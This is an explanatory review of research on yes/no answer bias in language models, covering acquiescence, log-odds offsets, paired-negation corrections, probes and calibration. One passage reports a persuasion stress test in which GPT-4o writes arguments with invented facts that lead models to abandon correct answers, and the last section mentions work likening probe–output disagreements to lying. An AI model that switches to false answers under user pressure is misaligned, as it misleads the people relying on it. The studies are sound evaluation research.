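People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit known as acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tests for the same habit in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o. It uses nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. One task is to decide whether a contract clause caps a party's liability.

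Each question came in five wordings. The neutral one offered two options, such as "Cap" and "Uncapped". The other four asked for "Yes" or "No". One asked whether the clause specifies a cap and another asked whether the model agrees that it does, and "No" means "Uncapped" in both. The third asked "Do you disagree…?", where "No" means "Cap". The fourth asked "Don't you agree…?", which is ambiguous even for people.

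In English, all five models chose the second option more often when a plain yes/no question let them do so by answering "no" than when the wording was neutral. The increase ranged from 31% in Llama 3.3 70B to 203% in Mistral. On the "disagree" questions, "no" meant the first option, yet all the models but Llama 3.3 70B still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral wording. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

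The "disagree" result looks different when compared with the number of "no" answers each model would have given if it had kept its neutral choices. The table shows that number beside the actual number for the 3,394 English answers per wording from two of the models.

| Wording | Llama 3.1 8B, consistent | Llama 3.1 8B, actual | Llama 3.3 70B, consistent | Llama 3.3 70B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
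| Plain yes/no | 479 | 1,391 | 1,626 | 2,131 |
| "Do you agree…?" | 479 | 1,115 | 1,626 | 2,105 |
| "Do you disagree…?" | 2,915 | 1,390 | 1,768 | 269 |

A consistent Llama 3.1 8B would have answered "no" 2,915 times, so 1,390 was too few, although Braun compared it with 479 and saw a large rise. All five models answered "no" too rarely in this sense. Their answers fit a tendency to reject the description they were given at least as well as a preference for the word "no", and some models may have misread "disagree". GPT-4o was the most consistent, answering "yes" 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed and "no" 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed.

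The neutral wording is also an imperfect baseline. Under it, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Cap" for 1,241 of the 1,246 clauses in the liability task and was right on about half of them. The plain yes/no question raised its accuracy to 80%, so many of its new "no" answers were corrections.

Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. The plain yes/no question raised Llama 3.1 8B's count for the second option from 311 to 721 in German but lowered it from 1,892 to 1,334 in Polish. Each language had only one task, and in both tasks "yes" meant that a clause was void or abusive. The difference from English may therefore come from the task as much as from the language.

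These were written answers, one per question, at a temperature of 1. More than 99% of the yes/no replies were just one of the two words. The valid mass must therefore have been close to 1, and the share of "no" answers estimates the average first-token probability of "No", but not the size of the margins. A wording that lowers every margin by 1 will change many answers if most margins are near 0, and hardly any if most are above 5 or below -5, so one model can have a larger rise in "no" answers than another without having a larger offset.

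Researchers who read the probabilities directly have found biases towards both "yes" and "no". *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) tested 16 open models from four families on questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. Without worked examples, all four families leaned towards "Yes" on questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?", but three leaned towards "No" when the answer depended on a sentence of context. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a negative bias in yes/no decisions on complex reasoning tasks. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found that models judged value statements and the sentiment of texts more negatively when given two options than when given a continuous scale.

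### Moral choices asked both ways

A model's preference for the word "no" is easy to mistake for a moral preference for doing nothing, because answering "no" to a question like "Should I report my colleague?" also recommends inaction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) separated the two preferences by rewording the question.

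In the preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung and colleagues first compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 participants, the researchers changed the wording so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings while the physical action stayed the same. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so its advice could depend on how the question was worded. The human participants did not show this tendency.

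According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' preference for "no" also appeared in more natural dilemmas, and people again did not share it. 404 Media reports that the researchers suspect the preference comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured the effect in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million sampled answers. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action. He measured bias as the probability that the model endorses the action when endorsing it means answering "yes", minus the probability when endorsing it means answering "no". This difference is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for one that always answers "no".

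Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. Huang also swapped the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no", and attributed −0.70 of this score to the word and −0.21 to its position. With reasoning, the total score moved 0.70 closer to zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, which looks almost unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and balanced which letter meant "yes", the model's bias towards affirming whatever the question proposed was +0.42. One explanation is that a bias towards the word "no" cancels this one in the ordinary format, so a small total can hide two large, opposing biases.

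The models' judgments were still fairly stable without the yes/no format. When Huang had the models give their decisions in free text and used another model to classify them, the classified decisions correlated with the models' ratings on numerical scales at a median of 0.87.

### Probabilities for a claim and its negation

Cheung and colleagues and Huang both worked with the answers models gave. Mohammad and Hasan applied the same idea to log probabilities, in the study of logical reasoning whose rescaling formula appeared earlier. They gave a model some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them, then asked the same about the conclusion's negation. They added the two rescaled probabilities of "YES":

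c = p(claim) + p(negation)

The premises can't entail both, so a total c above 1 is a contradiction. Mohammad and Hasan measure its size as max(0, c − 1). A model can avoid every contradiction by giving "YES" a low probability in both cases, but c, which they call the commitment score, will then be low. They also convert each pair into a verdict. A claim counts as true if its probability is at least 0.60 and exceeds that of its negation by at least 0.10, and as false if the reverse holds. Otherwise the verdict is "uncertain".

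The main test used 204 examples from FOLIO, a set of logic problems that supplies a negation for each conclusion.

| Model | Average c | Pairs with c above 1 | Verdict of true or false | Accuracy of those verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 78.9% | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.674 | 46.1% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.115 | 6.4% | 7.4% | 80.0% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.698 | 100% | 79.4% | 34.6% |

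Qwen 2.5 3B would rank first on contradictions alone. Mohammad and Hasan argue that it mostly avoided contradicting itself by not committing to an answer, and that its 80% accuracy rests on about 15 examples. TinyLlama contradicted itself on every pair. Mohammad and Hasan conclude that coherence trades off against commitment, although part of this follows from the arithmetic, since the size of a contradiction is calculated from c.

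"Refusing to commit" is also a doubtful description of the Qwen model, which gave "NO" an average probability of about 94%. The prompt defined "NO" as meaning that the conclusion did not follow, so "NO" is a definite answer. It is also the correct answer to both questions in the 62 examples where the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A perfect reasoner would total 1 on the other 142 examples and 0 on these, for an average of 0.70. Qwen 2.5 1.5B came close to that average without reasoning well, since its totals were 0.72 for true conclusions, 0.71 for false ones and 0.56 for undetermined ones.

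An offset could explain both extremes, since a strong offset towards "NO" produces totals near 0 and one towards "YES" produces totals near 2. The researcher then has to check whether the probabilities still carry any information about the content. In TinyLlama they seem to carry little. The verdict rule partly discounts an offset by comparing the two probabilities, yet it labelled 57.5% of the true conclusions and 48.4% of the false ones as true.

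### Removing the offset with a pair

The offset can be removed exactly under one assumption. Suppose the margin for a claim is the sum of a part that depends on its content and a constant offset. Negating the claim reverses the first part and leaves the second alone:

margin(claim) = content + offset

margin(negation) = −content + offset

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives the content. Adding the lines and halving gives the offset:

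content = (margin(claim) − margin(negation)) / 2

offset = (margin(claim) + margin(negation)) / 2

For example, a model with a margin of +3 for a claim and +1 for its negation answers "Yes" to both, with readings of 0.95 and 0.73. By Mohammad and Hasan's measure, it contradicts itself by 0.68. The content is (3 − 1) / 2 = +1 and the offset is (3 + 1) / 2 = +2. Without the offset, the readings would be 0.73 for the claim and 0.27 for its negation. The model leans moderately towards the claim, which neither answer shows on its own.

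The same offset doesn't change the written answers when the content is strong. If the content were +6, the margins would be +8 and −4, and the written answers would be a consistent "Yes" and "No". Huang found this pattern in the moral dilemmas, where the two wordings gave matching decisions when a model strongly favored one option and conflicting decisions when it was nearly undecided. He describes the pattern with a logistic curve, which amounts to a constant shift in log-odds for each model, so his results give the assumption some support.

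The correction needs no answer key, which makes it suitable for opinions and values. A common alternative needs a key to build a calibration set in which each answer is right equally often. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, average the log probability of each answer over such a set and subtract these averages from the scores of new questions. With 100 calibration questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a reading comprehension test from 59.0% to 87.9%. A set of claims and their exact negations is already balanced because one member of each pair is true, so a researcher can estimate an average offset from it without knowing which one.

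Subtracting an offset estimated from a prompt with no content can overcorrect the bias. In their 2025 study, Bhatt and Ivanova read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" straight after the token that marks the start of a text and subtracted those. Without worked examples in the prompt, this correction was so large that the average bias changed sign.

### When the correction fails

The correction goes wrong when the model misreads the negation. If it overlooks "not" in the example above, both margins are +3. The formula then gives a content of 0 and an offset of +3, even though the model has a real preference. Braun's liability task suggests how easily this can happen in a small model. Llama 3.1 8B was right 86% of the time when asked whether it agreed that a clause set a cap, but only 41% of the time when asked whether it disagreed, which is worse than guessing. The earlier check on statements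 with obvious answers should therefore include negated ones.

The offset may also differ between the two wordings, for instance because "not" in a sentence makes "No" a more likely next word. If the content is +1 and the offsets are +2 for the claim and 0 for the negation, the margins are +3 and −1, and the formula gives a content of +2. The error is half the difference between the offsets. Bhatt and Ivanova found that correction terms rarely transferred well between settings, which suggests that offsets could differ between wordings too. Only 10% of transfers between prompt formats, 10% between models and 22% between datasets kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. A claim and its negation in the same format are more alike than most of these settings, but the study didn't test such pairs.

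Some paired claims are not true opposites. A model may reasonably answer "no" to both "taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low", and in Mohammad and Hasan's test "NO" to both questions is sometimes correct. Margins of −4 and −4 then give a content of 0, the same as for a model with no information about the claims. Asking whether the claim is true and whether it is false is better than asking whether each side has been proved.

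Comparing several paraphrases of each statement can reveal these failures. One pair isn't enough, because two margins always fit a formula with two unknowns. If the estimated content varies widely between paraphrases, the assumption of a constant offset is wrong or the model doesn't understand some of the wordings.

### Arguments added to the conversation

The tests described so far reworded the question. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, kept the question the same and argued with the model. They used 420 general factual questions, 368 questions about medical research and 448 about whether a text is hateful. GPT-4o had answered all of them with at least 95% confidence.

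Each conversation contained up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. In one condition, the user repeated the claim ("I believe…"). In the others, the messages after the first added logical arguments, appeals to credible sources or appeals to emotion. GPT-4o wrote these messages and was allowed to make up facts. One message claiming that identical twins can be of different genders cited a genetics institute that had supposedly documented such cases.

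After each message, the researchers asked the question again, told the model to return only "Yes" or "No", and read the log probabilities of the first token. They kept this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns. They used it because a model may reject an argument in its written reply while its yes/no answer changes. The table gives the share of questions on which a model did not switch from the right answer to the wrong one within four messages, averaged over the four kinds of appeal.

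| Model | General facts | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% |

In Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of the changes in answer came after the first persuasive message. The smaller Qwen model resisted persuasion better than the larger one on medical questions, so larger models were not always harder to persuade. Asking the models to state their confidence along with each answer made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

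The study counts changed answers but doesn't report how far the margins moved. Two questions that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate their method show why this omission matters. For the question about twins, "No" had a probability of 89.9% and "Yes" 10.1%, a margin of −2.2. For a question about whether *Melrose Place* is a spin-off of *90210*, the margin was −0.7. A message that raised both margins by 1 would change only the second answer.

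### Instability or a response to evidence

A person who hears a good argument should become less sure of the opposite view, so a shift is not a fault in itself. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. In log-odds, the scale on which margins are measured, it is an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the message would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.01, which is a margin of −4.6, and is then given a message that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true. The margin should rise by ln 20, or 3.0, to −1.6, which is a probability of 0.17, so the answer should stay "No". This calculation assumes the margin is a calibrated degree of belief, which the earlier evidence supports only for some models and prompts.

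Repeating a claim without evidence is the clearest test of instability. The first "I believe…" may carry a little information, but the second, third and fourth carry almost none, so the margin should hardly move after the first. Invented evidence is harder to judge. If a model can't look up a genetics institute, giving some weight to its report is reasonable. Many medical questions depend on what a particular study found, and a model may have little information about that study, so a reported finding should count for more. The lower resistance on medical questions could therefore be partly reasonable. Averages over all four kinds of appeal mix these cases.

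Other results look more like instability. A system prompt that assigned GPT-4o mini a persona with low self-esteem reduced its resistance to persuasion on general facts from 84.0% to 64.5%, though the prompt contained no information about the questions. Presenting the user as an authority raised Mistral 7B's resistance from 8.9% to 27.4%. Rewriting the messages to include statistics also made Llama 3.2 3B more resistant. A model that weighed evidence would normally be easier to persuade with authority and statistics.

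Huang and colleagues overstate what the check shows when they describe it as capturing "actual belief shifts rather than surface-level response patterns", because the persuasive messages are still in the prompt when the model answers. The conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, and a new conversation would start from the original margin. The model may also agree more readily with the user without treating the claim as more likely to be true.

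The paired correction could help separate these possibilities. Suppose the margins for a false claim and its negation are −3 and +3 before an argument, and +1 and +5 afterwards. The answer to the claim has changed from "No" to "Yes", but the content is still negative. It has moved only from −3 to (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, while the offset has risen from 0 to +3. Most of the apparent persuasion would then be a greater tendency to say "Yes". If the margins were instead +2 and −2 afterwards, the offset would still be 0 and the change would be entirely in the content. Even then, the researcher would need to know how good the argument was before calling the change a mistake.

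## A logic test in which the model always says yes

An offset can be strong enough that a model gives the same answer to every question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow.

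Its accuracy was therefore exactly 50%, the same as guessing. But the researchers knew the right answer to every question, so they could check whether the model's margins and hidden states still differed between valid and invalid conclusions.

### The task and the altered conclusions

The problems come from an existing collection of 30 proof structures with 8 to 16 steps each. Every structure appears in 20 subject areas, which makes 600 problems. The prompt listed the premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed by logical deduction.

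The test gave the model each problem twice, once with the true conclusion and once with a version that differed by a single change of meaning. Of the altered versions, 527 reversed the claim, 46 replaced one thing mentioned in the premises with another, and 27 exchanged two parts of the sentence. In one of these exchanges, the true conclusion was that an application builds successfully and that a module counts as tested. The altered version swapped "application" and "module", so it used the same words.

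A language model wrote these alterations and may have left traces that a classifier could detect. The researchers therefore made 503 more with fixed rules, such as turning a claim about some things into a claim about all of them. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all of these too.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden states from 29 structures, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this until they had tested every structure. Otherwise, the probe could have learned what a valid conclusion looks like in one structure and recognised it in another subject area. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, and layer 18 performed best every time.

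They preferred one-word answers because visible features of longer answers can explain a probe's success, a criticism that the next section takes up.

### From the hidden states to the written answer

The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The margin between "YES" and "NO", which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.887. The written answers didn't separate them at all.

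All 1,200 margins were above 0, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. The model always wrote its most probable token, so it never wrote "NO". A margin of about 2.9, or a reading of 0.95 for "YES", best separated valid from invalid conclusions. A conclusion with a reading of 0.93 was therefore more likely to be invalid, even though 0.93 seems like a confident "YES".

Listing "NO" before "YES" in the prompt made no difference. When the researchers asked whether the conclusion did *not* follow, accuracy fell to 38%. The model gave only 40 "NO" answers to this version, and 32 of them were about invalid conclusions, for which the right answer was now "YES". It seems to have largely overlooked the negation, and the paired-statement correction described in the previous section fails when a model misreads negation this way.

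A high AUC doesn't prove that the model checked the logic, because an altered conclusion may sound less plausible. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the conclusion alone. Its AUC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matching probe with the premises. For conclusions that the fixed rules had negated, the probe without premises reached 0.933, so plausibility explains most of that result. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the conclusion follows. The researchers don't report this check for the margin, so it's unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 comes from plausibility.

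### Three ways to lose a verdict

The network calculates the margin from its final hidden state, a list of numbers *h*. Each token has its own list of output weights, and the margin is

margin = (w(YES) − w(NO)) · h

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The output direction is the difference between the two lists of weights. Information in the hidden state affects the answer only if it changes this sum.

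Suppose the final hidden state is (3, 1) for a valid conclusion and (3, −1) for an invalid one. If the output direction is (1, 0), both margins are 3, so they don't show which conclusion is valid, although a probe could read this from the second number. If the output direction is (1, 0.5), the margins are 3.5 and 2.5, so the valid conclusion ranks higher, but both answers are still "YES".

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three explanations for uninformative written answers.

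| Failure | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Output direction misses the verdict | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| No verdict to find | Low | Low | Neither |

The errors on the logic test come mainly from a wrong threshold. The output direction also misses a little of the difference between valid and invalid conclusions, since the probe's AUC is 0.076 higher than the margin's. The distance between the average valid and invalid conclusions, relative to their spread, was 75% as large along the output direction as along the probe's direction.

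They wrote a maze task to look for a case with no verdict. An ant starts at (0, 0) and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the model has to answer whether the ant ends up at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so false positions looked as plausible as true ones. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

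Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which suggests that the model had partly computed the position. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the margin reached 0.799 on the maze task, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

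The result on long paths shows only that a linear probe found very little before the model answered. A more complex classifier might find more, and the model might solve the same path if it could write down the position after each move.

A wrong threshold can't explain an AUC below 0.5, because adding the same amount to every margin leaves their order unchanged. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes this point about the study by Villuri and colleagues and reports cases that a threshold doesn't explain. He tested whether models could tell true negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", from false ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, probes separated the statements perfectly, but the margins had AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.27, respectively, calculated from his sensitivity scores.

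In Apertus, false negated statements usually had a higher margin for "True" than true ones. Both models may have responded to whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". A probe trained on statements without negation made this mistake, although Laubrock didn't check whether the models' answers matched the probe's item by item. Training on example dialogues largely corrected the answers in both models. Two other base models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, ranked the negated statements perfectly without this training.

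### One threshold, four examples or more reasoning

If the threshold is the problem, moving it should improve accuracy. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the 30th, again holding out each structure in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

This is about as much as any threshold could achieve. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the best possible accuracy depends only on the AUC:

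best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.887 gives an accuracy of about 80%. The probe's AUC of 0.964 gives 90%, and its actual accuracy was 89.8%.

Few-shot prompting gave nearly the same result as the fitted threshold. The researchers put four worked examples from two of the structures in the prompt and tested the model on the 1,120 questions from the other 28. It wrote "YES" 564 times and "NO" 556 times, and 81.4% of its answers were right.

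They also compared the margins of the same questions with and without the examples.

| Measure | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Margins above 0 | 100% | 52.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy by first token | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples removed almost all of the offset and barely changed the AUC. The two sets of margins had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples slightly changed the order of the questions as well as shifting the margins. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the shift. This supports the earlier explanation of why extra examples mainly improved calibration in the study by Kadavath and colleagues.

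Worked examples can improve the ranking in other tasks. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, 16 labelled examples reliably improved the ranking in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. The examples showed which features of the text went with which label, and without them some models had linked those features to the opposite label.

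In the logic test, letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. Even the best threshold on the original margins would give only about 81%, so the reasoning must have improved the margins' ranking, for instance by letting the model work through steps it couldn't complete in a single pass. Villuri and colleagues therefore see the result as consistent with added computation.

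But 90.2% is close to the 89.8% that the probe achieved on the hidden states from the direct question. Reasoning might have helped the model state an answer it had already computed, without improving that answer. The researchers leave the mechanism open. Checking whether the model, after reasoning, correctly answered the questions that the probe got wrong would help distinguish the two explanations.

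### Larger models and different labels

Villuri and colleagues repeated the test with two larger Qwen3 models. In the table, "forced choice" means taking whichever of "YES" and "NO" has the higher logit as the answer, regardless of what the model writes.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
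| Fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margins above 0 | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The larger models had almost no offset, and their margins ranked the conclusions nearly as well as the probes did. But the largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's. The largest model wrote neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 replies, which the researchers counted as wrong. Of its other replies, 93.7% were right.

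For the 8-billion-parameter model, forced choice, which ignores all tokens except yes and no, raises accuracy from 84.8% to 94.3% without any fitting. The researchers present the fitted threshold as a repair for this model too, but it reaches 94.2%, so its whole gain comes from ignoring the other tokens. Forced-choice accuracy shows how well the model can judge, but users would see worse results because nearly one reply in ten was unusable.

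The offset also depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three wordings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0 in either direction (rank correlation −0.93). Once the average was more than about two standard deviations from 0, accuracy was close to 50% however good the ranking was. A threshold fitted for one wording worked less well for another, so researchers need to refit it for every prompt.

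The remaining 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model had the right verdict but attached it to the wrong letter. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. Reversing the sign of the margin would have raised the AUC to 0.97, but only someone with an answer key could know to do this. Surveys that score answer letters have no such key, so a clear preference for one letter could mean the opposite of what it seems to.

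The models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, and both tasks used synthetic problems in English. The researchers don't know whether the results extend to natural questions with less certain answers. They suggest that the offset arises in small models before tuning, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin of 2.6 standard deviations, while the base 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset.

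Larger models also show strong biases in other tests. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short arguments with words such as "probably" and "might". They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "Yes" was right and questions where "No" was right, and used the lower of the two as its score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. Only nine models scored above 0.5, the score for random guessing.

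Qwen3-0.6B again answered "Yes" to almost everything, including 97% of the invalid arguments when the question contained no negation. Qwen3 4B, which had little offset in the other logic test, leaned towards "No" here and rejected more than half of the valid arguments. A model with little offset on one task can therefore have a larger one on another. Hasan and colleagues used written answers, so their results don't show how well the margins ranked the arguments.

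In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that size didn't determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral Small, each with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds on opposite sides of zero. The researchers also moved the threshold by adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's hidden states, which didn't significantly change how well the model distinguished the cases. Villuri and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states, so this is stronger evidence than theirs that threshold and ranking are separate.

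### Estimating the offset from an empty question

Researchers were correcting models' answers for an offset before today's chatbots existed. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that changing the order of four examples in a few-shot prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured answers that were common among the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt or were frequent in its training text.

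These biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it right 94% of the time.

Finding that threshold normally requires labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues instead replaced the review with "N/A", which has no content, so each answer should get 50%. In one case, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each answer's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". If "Positive" has 60% for a review, the results are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". With two answers, this method amounts to subtracting the margin for "N/A" from every other margin. It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

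In the logic test, the same method raised accuracy only from 50% to 55.9%. The estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset in their test depends on whether real content is present.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) offers a more specific explanation for tasks that compare two texts. If both texts are "N/A", the second follows from the first, so a model that leans towards "yes" may be answering correctly. Subtracting its margin for "yes" on that pair would then remove too much.

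Zhou and colleagues instead average the scores over a batch of real questions, without needing to know the answers, and subtract the average. Villuri and colleagues did almost the same, but subtracted the median margin from every margin, so that half of the answers became "YES" and half "NO". This gave 81.0% for the smallest model, the same as with the fitted threshold, and 94.7% for the largest.

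### Setting the zero point for values

Centring on the median worked because the researchers had made exactly half of the conclusions valid. But questions about values have no answer key, and nobody knows what share of them should be answered "Yes".

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether people should have each of ten rights, and the margins run from 3 to 6 with a median of 4.5. Centring on the median would record the model as opposing five of the rights. But the margins would be the same whether the model opposed five and had an offset of 4.5 or supported all ten and had no offset. Even when the margins rank the items perfectly, if the correct answer is "Yes" for 80% of the items, centring on the median gives the wrong answer for 30% of all items.

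A researcher can still report that the model leans more towards one right than another if the offset is about the same for both questions. The order alone doesn't show whether the model supports either right.

Worked examples don't solve the problem either, because someone has to choose their answers. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, a prompt with three positive reviews followed by a negative one led a version of GPT-3 to call nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Examples in a values survey could create a similar offset, and they would also show the model which values to express.

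A better approach is to define the zero point without using the yes/no answers. Dong and colleagues did this for practical decisions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a dry room. They gave each situation and each tool a number on a common scale and calculated how much closer the tool would bring the room to its normal state. If a room is two steps too dry and the humidifier adds two steps of moisture, the score is +2. A dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. The right answer is "Yes" whenever the score U is above 0, whatever the mix of questions. The researchers then fitted the curve

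P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(U − t)))

to each model's answers. The slope *a* measures how strongly the answers follow the score, and *t* is the score at which the model is equally likely to say "Yes" or "No". Of the 21 models whose threshold they could estimate well without reasoning, 18 had a *t* above 0, so they said "Yes" less often than the scores justified.

Moral questions have no agreed rule for calculating such a score. Huang's study of moral dilemmas, described in the previous section, used the model's own ratings instead. Each model rated a course of action and its alternative separately on numerical scales, with 24 variations of the question. The difference between the two ratings has a natural zero, where the model rates both options equally, so one can check whether the yes/no answers change at that point.

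The biases differed too much between models for any fixed correction to work. They show mainly when a model is nearly undecided, so a survey of questions on which it has firm views can hide a large bias. For Gemini 3 Flash, only three of 18 dilemmas were close enough to an even split to reveal much, and the fitted curves suggested two large biases in opposite directions.

Numerical ratings can also be biased. In Huang's tests, ratings from equivalent versions of a question differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the biases in the yes/no answers reached 0.9. The ratings are therefore a steadier reference point, but because they come from the same model, they can't show that its moral judgement is right.

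## Factual questions: token probabilities compared with internal states

In the logic test, probes on the hidden states ranked the conclusions better than the margin did, although the difference was tiny in the larger models. Burns, Ye and colleagues had claimed more broadly, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), that a model's internal states can show whether a statement is true more reliably than its outputs can. Their method uses no labelled examples and looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

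If this holds for factual questions in general, first-token reading understates how much factual information models encode, and a better prompt may not fix it. But a probe can also be more accurate than the token probabilities for simpler reasons. Most probes are trained on labelled answers, while a yes/no prompt often contains none, and a probe may pick up surface features that happen to correlate with correct answers.

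### Two older models and three kinds of disagreement

Some researchers had compared disagreements between a model's token probabilities and its internal states to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how many of these disagreements fit that description in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that were already old at the time. In one example, the token probabilities favour "yes" for the question "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe of the model's internal states favours "no".

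The researchers used BoolQ, which has yes/no questions based on search queries, SciQ, which has science exam questions, and CREAK, which has true and false factual claims. For BoolQ and CREAK, they rescaled the probabilities of "true" and "false", and for SciQ they compared the probabilities of one right and one wrong answer. They trained the probe, a linear classifier, on labelled question–answer pairs from the same dataset. The table gives the accuracy of each method and of a weighted average of the two.

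| Dataset and model | Token probabilities | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

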